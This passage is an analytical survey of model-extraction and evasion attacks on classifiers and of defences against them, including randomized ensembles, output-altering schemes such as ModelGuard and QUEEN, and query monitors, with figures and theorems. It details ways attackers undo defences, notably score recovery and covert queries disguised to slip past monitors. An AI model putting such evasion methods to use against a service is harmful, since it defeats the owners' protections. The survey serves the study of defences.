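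They also tested three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each failed completely against attacks on itself but was right about 87% of the time against attacks on the others. An attack on one member should therefore leave an evenly mixed pool right about 58% of the time. ARC, which can combine changes aimed at several members, left it right only 14.9% of the time. Even if members differ enough to resist attacks on one another, the pool may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for all of them.

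ARC requires access to the members' internals, so these experiments measure the danger from an attacker who already has good copies of the members, not from an attacker who has only hard labels. As described earlier, vote shares can reveal the members, but no experiment here recovered the members that way and then ran ARC on the copies.

### When switching still helps

In a later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when switching between two classifiers helps against an attacker who knows both. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each classifier, and R the share on which the attacker can fool either one but no single change fools both. An even mix is best if

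R > |η₁ − η₂|,

and the attacker's success rate is then (η₁ + η₂ − R)/2. Otherwise the more robust classifier alone is at least as good. They note the resemblance to Vorobeychik and Li's rule for imitation error, which also chooses between an even mix and one classifier. The new rule, however, uses separate weaknesses to attack where the old one uses disagreement on ordinary inputs.

The condition also explains why the mixture from 2020 failed. Its second network had no resistance to attacks on itself, so η₂ was 1. On the ten kinds of object, the first network's η₁ was about 0.54, so R would have had to exceed 0.46. That would require that, on about 84% of the images where an attacker could fool the first network, no change fooled both. Dbouk and Shanbhag observe that a high R is hard to achieve in practice because attacks transfer between networks.

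They also trained better pools, in which each new network learned from attacks on the whole pool, including itself. Five small networks trained this way classified 47.4% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42.0% for one network. Five networks that were adversarially trained independently reached 45.8%, so much of the gain did not require the new method. If an attacker could fool each of five networks on 58% of inputs, a switching pool could in theory fail as little as 11.6% of the time, but the trained pool failed 52.6% of the time.

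All these figures are for an attacker who gets one attempt. An attacker who can retry until the defense selects a vulnerable member succeeds on every input where at least one member is vulnerable. Against such an attacker, switching is never more robust than using the least robust member alone.

A fixed classifier can also outperform a randomised one when the attacker has only a single attempt. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that for any randomised classifier with two classes, some deterministic one outperforms it under attack. A random pool can still beat each of its members, because the better fixed classifier may lie outside the pool. In the example with two filters, a fixed rule that blocks a message if either filter does would stop every change shorter than 1.41, though it would also block more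 legitimate mail.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to build a fixed substitute for a randomized classifier by making enough random draws in advance and taking the majority vote of those same draws on every input. With high probability, the substitute is about as robust as the original, and the number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attacks considered.

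### Do adversarially trained targets resist copying?

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, found that adversarial training, which makes a target harder to fool, can also make it easier to copy. They trained image classifiers with and without altered examples and queried them with up to 50,000 images from unrelated collections. The surrogates had a different architecture and learned from the targets' full probability scores. For the house-number classifiers, agreement with the target on test images was as follows.

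| Queries | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained targets, average of eight | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.5% | 62.3% | 65.8% |
| 25,000 | 72.0% | 75.6% | 78.7% |
| 50,000 | 84.8% | 86.1% | 87.4% |

The advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows, and at 50,000 queries one of the eight trained targets was slightly harder to copy than the ordinary one. The headline figure of up to 1.2 times higher accuracy and agreement, which covers all three datasets, therefore describes the most favourable cases. Two of the eight targets also have identical results, to two decimal places, at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which may be a transcription error.

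The targets may not be typical of adversarial training. Khaled and colleagues made one set of altered images, added it to the training data and retrained, whereas the standard method makes new altered images throughout training. The standard method usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but all eight of these targets were slightly more accurate than the ordinary classifier. A harder form of training could affect copying differently.

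Khaled and colleagues also found that robustness carried over from target to surrogate. Surrogates of adversarially trained targets classified altered images about as well as the targets did, and better than surrogates of ordinary targets. Their discussion suggests that the altered images were designed to fool the targets. If so, the result may partly reflect attacks that failed to transfer to the surrogates, and attacks designed for the surrogates could succeed more often. An evader needs attacks to transfer in the other direction, from surrogate to target, and higher agreement on ordinary test images does not guarantee that they will.

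## How well do ensembles and altered outputs protect neural networks?

Suppose a defender runs three neural networks on every input and returns the average of their scores. The average is a fixed function of the input, so the error floor is zero, just as it is for a single network. An attacker could in principle match it by training three networks and averaging them too. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) similarly describes a fixed committee of networks as "just another target model" for inputs designed to fool a classifier.

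An ensemble that always gives the same input the same answer can only make copying harder in practice. Its decision boundary may be more complicated than a single network's and take more queries to learn. The attacker may use a type of surrogate that fits the ensemble badly. The ensemble may also give misleading answers to the kinds of queries attackers tend to send. A defender can also mislead attackers by altering the scores of a single network.

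### Networks trained to disagree

Attackers who lack the target's training data often query the target with unrelated photographs or synthetic images. In *Protecting DNNs from Theft using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021) train the members of an ensemble, known as EDM, to give different answers to inputs unlike the training data. A function of the input selects which member answers each query. Every member is accurate on ordinary inputs, so ordinary users notice little, but an attacker's unusual queries get answers that change abruptly from one input to the next.

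Kariyappa and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2021) report that an ensemble of five networks lowered the accuracy of surrogates by up to almost 40 percent. They also report that the ensemble had minimal effect on the target's own accuracy and added negligible computation per query.

EDM, like the scheme described earlier in which a secret hash picks the classifier, is a fixed rule that looks random to the attacker. But EDM's members disagree mainly on unusual inputs. If they agree on 95% of ordinary photographs, an attacker who has such photographs will get the same answer for 95% of them whichever member replies.

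*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) states that attackers can make defences such as EDM ineffective by adapting their queries, but it relies on earlier theoretical work for this claim. In a later test against a standard attack that queries the target with natural images, EDM reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 85.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and from 53.0% to 41.2% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The attack was not adapted to EDM, so these figures don't show how well EDM would protect against an attacker who knew its design.

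### Training against a simulated attacker

That test comes from Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, who wanted a defence that does not depend on attackers sending unusual queries. They start with an accurate network and train a replacement for it, which the service then deploys. Let A(d) be the average mismatch between the replacement d and the original on ordinary images, and B(s, d) the average mismatch between a surrogate s and the replacement on the attacker's queries. The defender chooses d to minimise

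A(d) − λ · min_s B(s, d),

where λ sets how much resistance to copying matters. The problem has two levels because the attacker solves one minimisation inside the defender's. Training works as follows:

1. The defender crops, flips, distorts and recolours the training images to stand in for an attacker's queries.
2. A simulated attacker trains a surrogate for a few steps on the replacement's answers to these images.
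3. The defender adjusts the replacement to match the original's scores and the true labels on ordinary images, while moving its answers to the altered images away from the surrogate's.
4. The two sides take turns until training ends.

Distillation trains one network to match another's scores. Cheng and colleagues distil three networks with different architectures and average their scores (soft voting). They chose different architectures because a surrogate of a single network did best when it had the same architecture as its target, and no single network can have all three architectures.

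The table shows the accuracy of surrogates trained on synthetic images. They all have the same architecture, a small residual network, which is a common design for image classifiers.

| Images | What the attacker uses | No defence | Best earlier defence | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scores | 87.4% | 46.6% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard labels | 84.7% | 73.9% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scores | 58.7% | 18.0% | 15.3% |
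| CIFAR-100 | Hard labels | 72.6% | 53.0% | 55.8% |

The falls of 47 and 43 percentage points for attackers who use scores overstate the protection, because an attacker who receives scores can discard everything except the winning class and use the hard-label attack instead. The best of these attacks therefore falls from 87.4% to 71.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.6% to 55.8% on CIFAR-100, which are drops of 16.4 and 16.8 points. However, the hard-label attack needs a generator already trained on photographs of other things, which some attackers may not have.

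The attacks that used scores made 20 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 200 million on CIFAR-100, and those that used hard labels made 8 million and 10 million. With natural images as queries, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.0% to 28.8% on CIFAR-100, a better result than EDM's. On handwritten digits, an attacker with 2 million made-up queries got a surrogate that was right 11.8% of the time, barely better than guessing.

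The ensemble classified 95.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.9% for the original network. But the service has to run three networks for every query.

A surrogate with 71.0% accuracy must disagree with this ensemble on at least 24.5% of test images. Because the ensemble is a fixed rule, this high imitation error comes from poor learning. An attacker with labelled photographs could do better without querying the ensemble, since any network with 95% accuracy disagrees with it on at most about 9.5% of these images, the sum of their error rates. MISLEADER's protection matters most for tasks where attackers can't get their own labelled data.

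Each surrogate in these tests was a single network. Cheng and colleagues do not report results for an attacker who trains the same three architectures and averages their outputs, and they leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

### What MISLEADER's theorems bound

The two-level objective does not guarantee protection. Each simulated surrogate has the same architecture as the network it is copying, so some setting of its weights would copy that network exactly. The smallest possible B(s, d) is therefore zero for every d, and the penalty disappears from the objective. If the simulated attacker always found the best surrogate, the defender would do best to deploy whichever network worked best on ordinary images, with no protection. The experiments showed protection because the simulated attacker did not find a perfect copy, but a real attacker with better training might find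 one.

*MISLEADER* also contains two theorems, both of which give upper bounds. Theorem 1 compares the value of the objective on n training examples with its value over the whole distribution of inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most

2Kℜ + K√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here K is the largest possible loss, and ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions involved can match random plus and minus signs on n examples. Like the VC dimension, it is larger for richer classes of functions. Under the theorem, the training sample gives a fair estimate of the objective, but this does not rule out a perfect copy.

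A defender could turn Theorem 1 into a lower bound on the surrogate's loss by finding the best possible surrogate on the sample, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The defender would then have to divide the uncertainty in the objective by λ, which was at most 0.1 in the experiments, so an uncertainty of 0.01 would become at least 0.1 in the surrogate's loss.

Theorem 2 is about attackers who train on made-up images. It compares the surrogate's average loss on those images with its loss on real ones, and states that the two differ by at most

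2ρL · W₁.

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the made-up images must be moved for their distribution to match that of the real ones. L limits how fast the networks' scores can change with the input, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores.

Suppose the surrogate's loss is 0.1 on made-up images and the Wasserstein distance term in Theorem 2 is 0.5. The surrogate's loss on real images is then at most 0.6, but it could be zero. Doubling the distance raises the upper bound to 1.1, but the actual loss need not increase. Cheng and colleagues argue that a varied ensemble makes copying harder by increasing this distance. That may be true, but Theorem 2 doesn't imply it, because a defender needs a lower bound on the surrogate's loss and the theorem gives only an upper bound.

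### Altering the scores

Other defences leave the network alone and change the scores it returns. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, set three limits on such changes:

- The winning class stays the same.
- The altered scores are still valid, so none is negative and they add up to 1.
- The changes to all the scores, added up without regard to sign, come to at most ε.

For example, a service could return (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) in place of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The absolute changes add up to 0.6, and the first class still has the highest score. For any two valid sets of scores, this total can be at most 2.

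If a defence alters a classifier's output probabilities but keeps the top class, users who only want a label are unaffected. Attackers also receive the classifier's real label, however, so the lower bound on their error in imitating those labels remains zero. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) notes that an earlier defence of this kind fails against attackers who use hard labels.

An attacker can also try to undo the changes. One method, D-DAE, trains a network to convert altered scores back into the originals, using practice models whose true scores the attacker knows. In the ideal version of this attack, described by Tang and colleagues, an attacker who knows the defence applies it to every possible set of scores and records the results in a table. The attacker then looks up each altered answer and averages all the originals that lead to it. No other estimate has a smaller expected squared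 error. Adding random noise doesn't help against this attack, because an attacker with enough queries can average it away first.

If every original score vector is altered to a different output, the attacker can recover the original scores exactly, however misleading the altered ones look. ModelGuard-S, the stronger version of ModelGuard, therefore gives many score vectors the same output. For each class, it keeps an ordered list of score vectors. It replaces each new vector with the first one on the list that lies within ε of it. If there is none, it adds the new vector to the end of the list.

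Using the first match instead of the nearest means that the answer to a repeated query doesn't change as the list grows. When Tang and colleagues tried the nearest match, up to 5% of 50,000 answers changed the second time they sent the same queries. For a target that recognises 256 kinds of object, averaging the two answers to each query reduced the typical error in the recovered scores from 0.30 to 0.19.

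Information theory gives a lower bound on the attacker's error. For N answers with C scores each, the expected total squared error of any recovery method is at least

(NC/2πe) · e^(2h/(NC)),

where h is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the true scores remain once the attacker has seen the altered ones. Strictly, one score in each answer should be left out, with C − 1 replacing C, because it follows from the others. Otherwise h is minus infinity and the bound is zero.

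Suppose a two-class service reveals only that the positive score lies between 0.55 and 0.95, with all values equally likely. The attacker's best guess is 0.75, with an expected squared error of 0.4²/12, or about 0.013. The lower bound on this error is 0.4²/(2πe), or about 0.009, which is correct and fairly tight. But the attacker already knows that the label is "positive". The bound limits how accurately anyone can recover the scores, but it sets no minimum error for imitating the labels.

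The entropy must also account for everything the attacker knows, including the query. For example, an attacker who sends a clear photograph of a cat can guess the true scores better than the altered answer alone would allow.

### Attackers who recover the scores

Tang and colleagues tested these defences by querying the target with 50,000 natural images and training surrogates with the same architecture as the target. The table shows the lowest imitation error that any of their attacks achieved.

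| Images | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | ModelGuard-W | ModelGuard-S | Hard labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 12.1% | 12.1% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| 200 bird species | 20.3% | 20.3% | 26.2% | 40.7% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.0% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 35.8% | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 10.4% | 12.0% | 12.9% | 11.9% |

ModelGuard-W chooses the scores within the limit that would most mislead an attacker who trusts them. Against such an attacker, it reduced the surrogate's accuracy on the bird species from 71.3% to 32.1%. An attacker who ignored the scores and trained only on labels reached 49.1%, and one who recovered the original scores reached 67.7%.

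Adaptive Misinformation is an older defence that detects unusual queries and answers them with a deliberately wrong model. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa, 2019) reported that the defence lowered accuracy by up to 40% for surrogates and by less than 0.5% for ordinary users. In the retest on bird species, it lowered the accuracy of a naive attacker's surrogate from 71.3% to 52.1%, but score recovery restored it to 71.6%. Users lost about one percentage point of accuracy.

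The recovery attack in these tests was stronger than a real attacker could manage. A table of all possible scores would be far too large, so Tang and colleagues sampled only scores close to the true ones, which a real attacker doesn't know. The results for Adaptive Misinformation and ModelGuard-W are therefore closer to a worst case than to what a real attack would likely achieve.

Returning only hard labels protected the targets about as well as ModelGuard-S did, though attackers regained some of the missing information by sending several slightly altered copies of each image and averaging the labels. A hard label gives no indication of confidence, whereas the scores from ModelGuard-S could in most cases still help a customer spot images unrelated to the target's task, even with ε as high as 1.5.

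### Answers that reverse the training

In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) go further and try to make the surrogate worse with every answer. QUEEN maps each query to a point in a plane, where the training examples of each class form a cluster. Queries near the centre of a cluster reveal the most, so QUEEN tracks how much of each central region a user's queries have covered. Once coverage passes a threshold, QUEEN starts falsifying its answers there. For queries outside the central regions, it distorts the scores but keeps the winning class.

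QUEEN's falsified answers are designed to reverse the usual training step. If a surrogate currently predicts p and the answer is y, training moves the prediction in the direction y − p. QUEEN returns 2p − y instead, which reverses the direction to p − y. Suppose the true scores are (0.9, 0.1) and the surrogate predicts (0.6, 0.4). QUEEN returns (0.3, 0.7), and training pushes the surrogate further from the truth. The defender can't see p, so QUEEN estimates it from practice surrogates. When 2p − y is not a valid set of scores, QUEEN returns the valid set that points most nearly in the same direction.

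QUEEN reduced the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.4% to 10.0%, the same as guessing, when the attacker trained on its altered answers unchanged. But the surrogate reached 81.2% when the attacker kept only the labels, and 84.2% when the attacker recovered the scores. The lowest imitation error was 13.5% with QUEEN and 11.8% without any defence. On the dataset with 256 kinds of object, it was 24.4% with QUEEN and 13.9% without.

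QUEEN can return wrong labels, which lowered accuracy for ordinary users by 1.7 to 3.7 percentage points on the four image collections. In the same tests, returning only hard labels did not reduce accuracy and produced an imitation error of 12.9% on CIFAR-10 and 20.9% on the collection with 256 kinds of object. QUEEN's imitation errors were 0.6 and 3.5 points higher, respectively.

Chen and colleagues conclude that QUEEN outperforms other defences, including ModelGuard, in most cases. They tested only ModelGuard-W, which they say is usually the better version. In Tang and colleagues' results, the other version does better against attackers who recover scores.

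QUEEN's paper also offers a theorem about how many truthful answers a defender can safely give. It sets the limit at

ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

answers, where ε is the surrogate's error and δ a probability of failure. For ε = 5% and δ = 1%, this is about 1,060. But the formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a number of examples that is enough to measure a fixed classifier's error accurately. It doesn't show that fewer are too few to learn from. The threshold filter described earlier is a counterexample, because 93 random messages were enough to copy it to within 5% with 99% confidence. The paper's other theoretical guarantee against attackers who recover scores is the entropy bound from *ModelGuard*.

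### How much must users lose?

As with random switching, the error floor of a defence that changes labels can't exceed the harm it does to users, measured by how often it changes an answer. The original classifier could itself serve as the surrogate, and it disagrees with the defended answers exactly that often. Any larger imitation error must come from limits on the attacker's queries, knowledge or training method.

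*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) describes a defence that reaches this limit. The service answers by coin toss in a region containing a share 2ε of inputs. Half of those answers are wrong, so users see an error of ε. The attacker learns nothing about the original labels in that region. If another plausible classifier has the opposite labels there and matches the original everywhere else, the attacker can't tell which is the original, and choosing between them at random gives an average error of ε. With coin tosses on 10% of inputs, the users' error and the attacker's average error are both 5%.

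A defence that hides labels by flipping them at random has to flip them with probability 0.5. Xian and colleagues compare their theory with an existing defence that flips labels near the boundary with probability 0.48. If that service made a new random choice for each query, an attacker could recover the original label with 95% confidence by repeating a query about 3,700 times. Other knowledge, such as a few true labels from the region, would also help the attacker identify it.

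In *Model Privacy*, Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) extend the comparison to services that predict numbers, such as house prices. They define utility loss as the average squared change to the answers, and the privacy level as the error of the best attacker in a given set on the function that is hardest to copy. They compare defences with the same utility loss. The table applies their growth rates to a smooth function of two features and a utility loss of 0.25, ignoring constants.

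| Change to the answers | Attacker's error after 10,000 answers | After 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Strongly correlated noise | 0.045 | 0.016 |
| The same amount added every time | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Independent noise averages out, so it harms users far more than it harms the attacker. Correlated noise averages out more slowly. The example assumes that the correlation between two answers falls with the distance between them to the power of 0.2. A constant amount added to every answer never averages out. Wang and colleagues prove that no defence can achieve a better growth rate than this against attackers who predict by averaging nearby answers.

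That proof doesn't cover an attacker who looks for the shift. Someone who compares the service's answers with a few dozen real sale prices could estimate the shift and subtract it from every prediction. The results for the two kinds of noise are stronger in this respect because they hold for every learning method, but the attacker's error still shrinks towards zero.

Wang and colleagues also show that a defender who knows the attacker's method can make the attacker lose more than users do. In their example, the attacker fits polynomials and chooses the degree automatically. The defence alters the outputs so that a high degree looks right, and the attacker then fits a curve that has large errors on new inputs. The ratio of the attacker's error to the users' loss can grow without limit. But the theorem assumes the attacker's method is fixed in advance, and an adaptive attacker could use a different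 one.

One proposed defence for classifiers raises the score of whichever class is most common among the queries. It was tested on a detector of toxic comments trained on about 160,000 sentences. Without the defence, 1,000 queries were enough to train a surrogate with 85% accuracy. With it, the surrogates labelled nearly every comment the same way.

However, the detector's own answers move in the same direction. If the defence adds 1 to the logarithm of the "normal" score, a comment the detector rates 60% likely to be toxic comes out as 64% likely to be normal. Applying the same shift to every comment does not change their ranking by toxicity, so an attacker with a few labelled comments could estimate a better cut-off and undo much of the damage.

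### The defences compared

The table compares the defences on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the surrogate's accuracy without and with the defence.

| Defence | Tested against adaptive attackers? | Accuracy lost by users | Attack using hard labels | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | No | Little | – | 85.4% → 68.5% |
| MISLEADER | No | None | 84.7% → 71.0% | 87.4% → 71.0% |
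| Hard labels only | Yes | None | No change | 87.9% → 86.2% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | Yes | 1.3 points | 83.5% → 80.3% | 87.9% → 87.1% |
| ModelGuard-S | Yes | None | No change | 87.9% → 85.4% |
| QUEEN | Yes | 2.7 points | 83.8% → 81.2% | 87.4% → 84.2% |

Only EDM and MISLEADER had large effects, and they were also the only defences that these tests did not expose to adaptive attackers. Against such attackers, the other four lowered the best surrogate's accuracy by about one to three points. EDM and MISLEADER may be better because they change the network's behaviour and not just its scores, but QUEEN and ModelGuard-W also looked excellent until attackers stopped trusting the scores.

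CIFAR-10 is also an unfavourable test for defences that hide or alter scores, because with only ten classes the label alone gives the attacker most of the useful information. On the dataset of 200 bird species, returning only labels lowered the best surrogate's accuracy from 71.3% to 53.3%, and ModelGuard-S lowered it to 55.6%.

The rows come from different experiments, and results can differ even between experiments that appear similar. The ModelGuard and QUEEN papers both describe copying an undefended bird-species classifier with the same architecture, query source and number of natural images. One reports a surrogate accuracy of 71.3% and the other 80.8%, a gap larger than most of the effects in the table.

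Retests of MeCo, a defence that retrains the network to resist copying, also conflict. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports that a hard-label attack evades MeCo completely. In the MISLEADER tests, MeCo still reduced the accuracy of the same kind of attack by about eight points on CIFAR-10.

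## Can resistance to imitation be proved?

Experiments cover only the attacks that researchers have tried, whereas a proof covers every attack that meets its assumptions. A proof can give a defender any of three guarantees:

- a limit on what any number of queries reveals;
- a minimum number of queries, which holds however much computing power the attacker has;
- a minimum amount of computation, which holds even if the attacker already has enough answers to determine a good copy.

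Random switching between classifiers gives the first guarantee, a lower bound on imitation error, even for deployed networks. But that bound is low for accurate targets and zero for classifiers that use a fixed rule, whose owners need one of the other two guarantees.

### Networks that take too long to copy

In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove that some networks take too much computation to copy, even for an attacker who can query any input and see the network's exact numerical output. The proof assumes that at least one of two problems used in cryptography, decisional Diffie–Hellman and Learning with Errors, has no efficient solution. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every ReLU network of a certain fixed depth, even to within a small constant average squared error on normally distributed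 inputs.

The proof uses pseudorandom functions. Anyone with the secret key can compute such a function, but nobody without the key can efficiently tell its outputs from random ones. Small networks can compute these functions, so an attacker who could predict such a network's output on new inputs could tell the function's outputs from random ones without the key. Earlier results covered only inputs made of bits. The 2022 proof extends them to continuous inputs with networks that round each feature to a bit and output zero wherever the rounding would be unreliable.

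These networks are built around a key, so the theorem, like the earlier hardness results, has little bearing on ordinary trained networks. It suggests that computational hardness better protects something the defender chose at random, such as the key in the scheme that picks a classifier by hashing the input.

The failure of known attacks is weaker evidence than a proof. The 2019 attack that computed a network's weights needed precise scores, but Carlini and colleagues later found one that needs only hard labels, and argued that it takes polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that this isn't always true. The attack has to observe each unit switching on or off, and in deep networks some units almost never switch. The number of queries needed to observe such a unit switching can grow exponentially with depth,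 and ignoring the unit causes errors in later layers.

Ito and colleagues also found a way around this by inferring the effect of the stuck units from the next layer, so it is not a lower bound on every attack. The resulting copy gives the same outputs as the original as long as those units stay stuck, which they almost always do. Attacks of this kind have so far worked only on modest networks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports experiments on fully connected networks and on a version of LeNet-5, a small image classifier. Some of the tests on larger inputs were only partly black-box.

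Proving NP-hardness doesn't prove resistance to imitation either. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) states that recovering a model from a probe trained to measure its bias is NP-hard. The proof is about deciding whether B queries are enough to tell every pair of candidate models apart, which an attacker doesn't have to do. An attacker can repeatedly choose the query that separates the most remaining pairs, and the number of queries used will be within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. NP-hardness is also a worst-case result, so it may not apply to the deployed model.

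### Complete and sound monitors

Many proposed defences watch for suspicious queries instead of changing the classifier. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Ari Karchmer gives a general theory of these observational defences, which examine the distribution of a client's queries and decide whether to keep answering. A defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches clients who try to copy the model and stops them from succeeding. A defence that blocks no one is complete, but soundness usually requires blocking some clients. Blocking everyone makes the defence sound but also shuts out honest clients, so it is not complete.

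A defence with both properties can give provable security. Suppose honest clients send random draws from a known distribution, and the monitor blocks anyone whose queries don't look like such draws. An attacker who avoids detection then learns roughly what they could learn from random examples. If the target comes from a class that is hard to learn from random examples, the attacker can't make a good copy. The class has to be hard on average, because worst-case hardness could come from a few classifiers that no one deploys.

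There are plausible candidates for such classes. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) shows, under a cryptographic assumption, that several classes are hard to learn from random examples, including shallow ReLU networks and rules that require an input to pass several linear tests at once. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that networks with a single hidden layer are hard to learn when the inputs follow a bell curve and the answers contain a little random noise.

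Attackers who can choose their queries and see exact outputs can easily learn the same kind of network. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm for learning any ReLU network with one hidden layer. A monitor that forced attackers to send random-looking inputs would seem to take away their main advantage.

Karchmer's main theorem covers models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. For these models, no efficient observational defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound, unless a standard cryptographic assumption about noisy parity rules is false. The proof uses an attack that chooses all its queries in advance and works against any such defence, regardless of how the monitor works.

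### Queries that look random

The attack comes from covert learning. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) starts with a biologist whose laboratory experiments anyone can watch, and who wants to design them so that they teach onlookers nothing useful. In model extraction, the attacker corresponds to the biologist and the service's monitor to the onlookers.

Suppose a classifier's inputs have 100 yes-or-no features, and it answers "positive" when an odd number of the features on a secret list are present, with some answers flipped at random. An attacker can find the list by querying inputs that each have only one feature present, repeating each query to average out the flips. But these queries are conspicuous, and anyone watching the queries and answers would also learn the list. Uniformly random inputs would look harmless, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the list from noisy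 answers to them. The assumption that no efficient way exists is called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN).

A covert learner gets the benefit of chosen queries by disguising each one as a random input and keeping a secret that lets it interpret the answers. Formally, an efficient observer must be able to use random examples alone to generate data that looks the same as everything they see. This must hold even if the observer has other information about the function, which matters because a service knows its own model.

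For some simple rules, an attacker can disguise its queries without relying on a cryptographic assumption. Suppose the target's answer depends on only a few features, and the attacker already has its answers to some random inputs that the monitor never saw. The attacker flips one randomly chosen feature in each input and submits the result. These modified inputs are still random, so even a monitor with unlimited computing power sees nothing unusual. If the answer changes, the attacker learns that the flipped feature matters.

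Canetti and Karchmer prove that covert learning is possible for four kinds of task, all with inputs made of uniformly random bits.

| What the learner recovers | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A parity rule with noisy answers | LPN is hard even when few answers are flipped |
| The strongest correlations between any yes-or-no function and parities of a few features | LPN resists even subexponential algorithms |
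| A rule about as accurate as the best decision tree of polynomial size | The same |
| A rule that depends on a number of features at most logarithmic in the total | None, but the learner needs private labelled examples |

A subexponential algorithm can take longer than any polynomial-time algorithm but less time than an exponential one, so the assumption in the middle two rows is stronger than usual.

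Progress since 2021 has been slow. Anand, Caro and colleagues, including Karchmer, write in *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) that the original model has produced few new algorithms, perhaps because its requirements are so strict. They remove the hardness assumptions by giving the learner a second, private source of information, mostly in quantum settings.

One classical example is a noise-free parity rule over n features. The learner obtains n − k suitable examples in public, which leave 2^k possible rules, and then uses 2^k private statistics to identify the right one. With n = 100 and k = 10, an observer who sees the 90 public examples has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the rule. Someone copying a commercial classifier usually has no private source of such statistics.

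### What this implies for monitoring

How much a monitor can achieve depends on how hard the target is to learn. If the target can be learned from random examples, an attacker who has ordinary inputs can query it like a customer, and analyzing the distribution of queries won't help. If the target can't be learned even from chosen queries, as with the networks that compute pseudorandom functions, the service doesn't need a monitor. Monitoring can therefore make a difference only for targets that can be learned from chosen queries but not from random examples. Polynomial-size decision trees are believed to be such a case, and for them Karchmer's theorem rules out a general guarantee for efficient monitors.

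The theorem doesn't show that monitoring fails in practice. Canetti and Karchmer's disguised queries look like uniformly random strings of bits, which would stand out among photographs or emails. Karchmer extends the method to some distributions in which features are independent but not uniform, though only for rules that depend on a logarithmic number of features. Words in real emails aren't independent, because the presence of one makes others more likely. No one has shown how to disguise queries as natural images while learning a large network from them.

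The theorem also assumes the attacker can make any polynomial number of queries. A service that limits each account to 1,000 queries could still prevent copying, as long as honest customers need fewer and attackers can't open many accounts.

Existing monitors have more basic problems. The monitor PRADA assumes that the distances between an honest user's queries follow a bell curve. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, point out that PRADA doesn't generalise to attacks that send only natural images. Other monitors store past queries and look for ones that are too similar, which attackers often produce by gradually adjusting an input. Hooda et al., in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper bounds on the detection rates of such monitors and show how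 detection trades off against false alarms. These results limit how well a defender can detect attacks, so they don't establish the minimum effort an attacker needs.

### A minimum number of queries for evasion

Otto and colleagues note that for many kinds of model, nobody has worked out how many queries it takes to recover the model completely, but some theory exists for evasion. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) study an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the task, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training data. The attacker asks q yes-or-no questions about the classifier and then decides how to alter every input, within a size limit. The attack succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as an attacker who knew the classifier exactly could.

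Their lower bound comes from counting. With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different plans for altering inputs. Suppose each plan works against at most a share π of the classifiers that training might have produced. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker then needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/π).

If the largest fraction of classifiers that any one plan works against, π, is one in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries for a 99% chance of success. The bound depends on how uncertain the attacker is about the decision boundary. If training nearly always gives the same boundary, one plan works almost every time and the attacker may need no queries. The bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/π, so guaranteeing that an attack takes 1,000 queries requires a π of about 2^(−1000).

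Głuch and Urbanke's clearest example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The inputs lie on two parallel lines, one for each class. Each part of the boundary depends only on nearby training examples, so knowing one part reveals little about the rest. An attacker who wants to cause close to the maximum number of errors needs queries in proportion to the number of training examples. If the boundary is a straight line instead, the attacker can locate it with two searches, however large the training set is.

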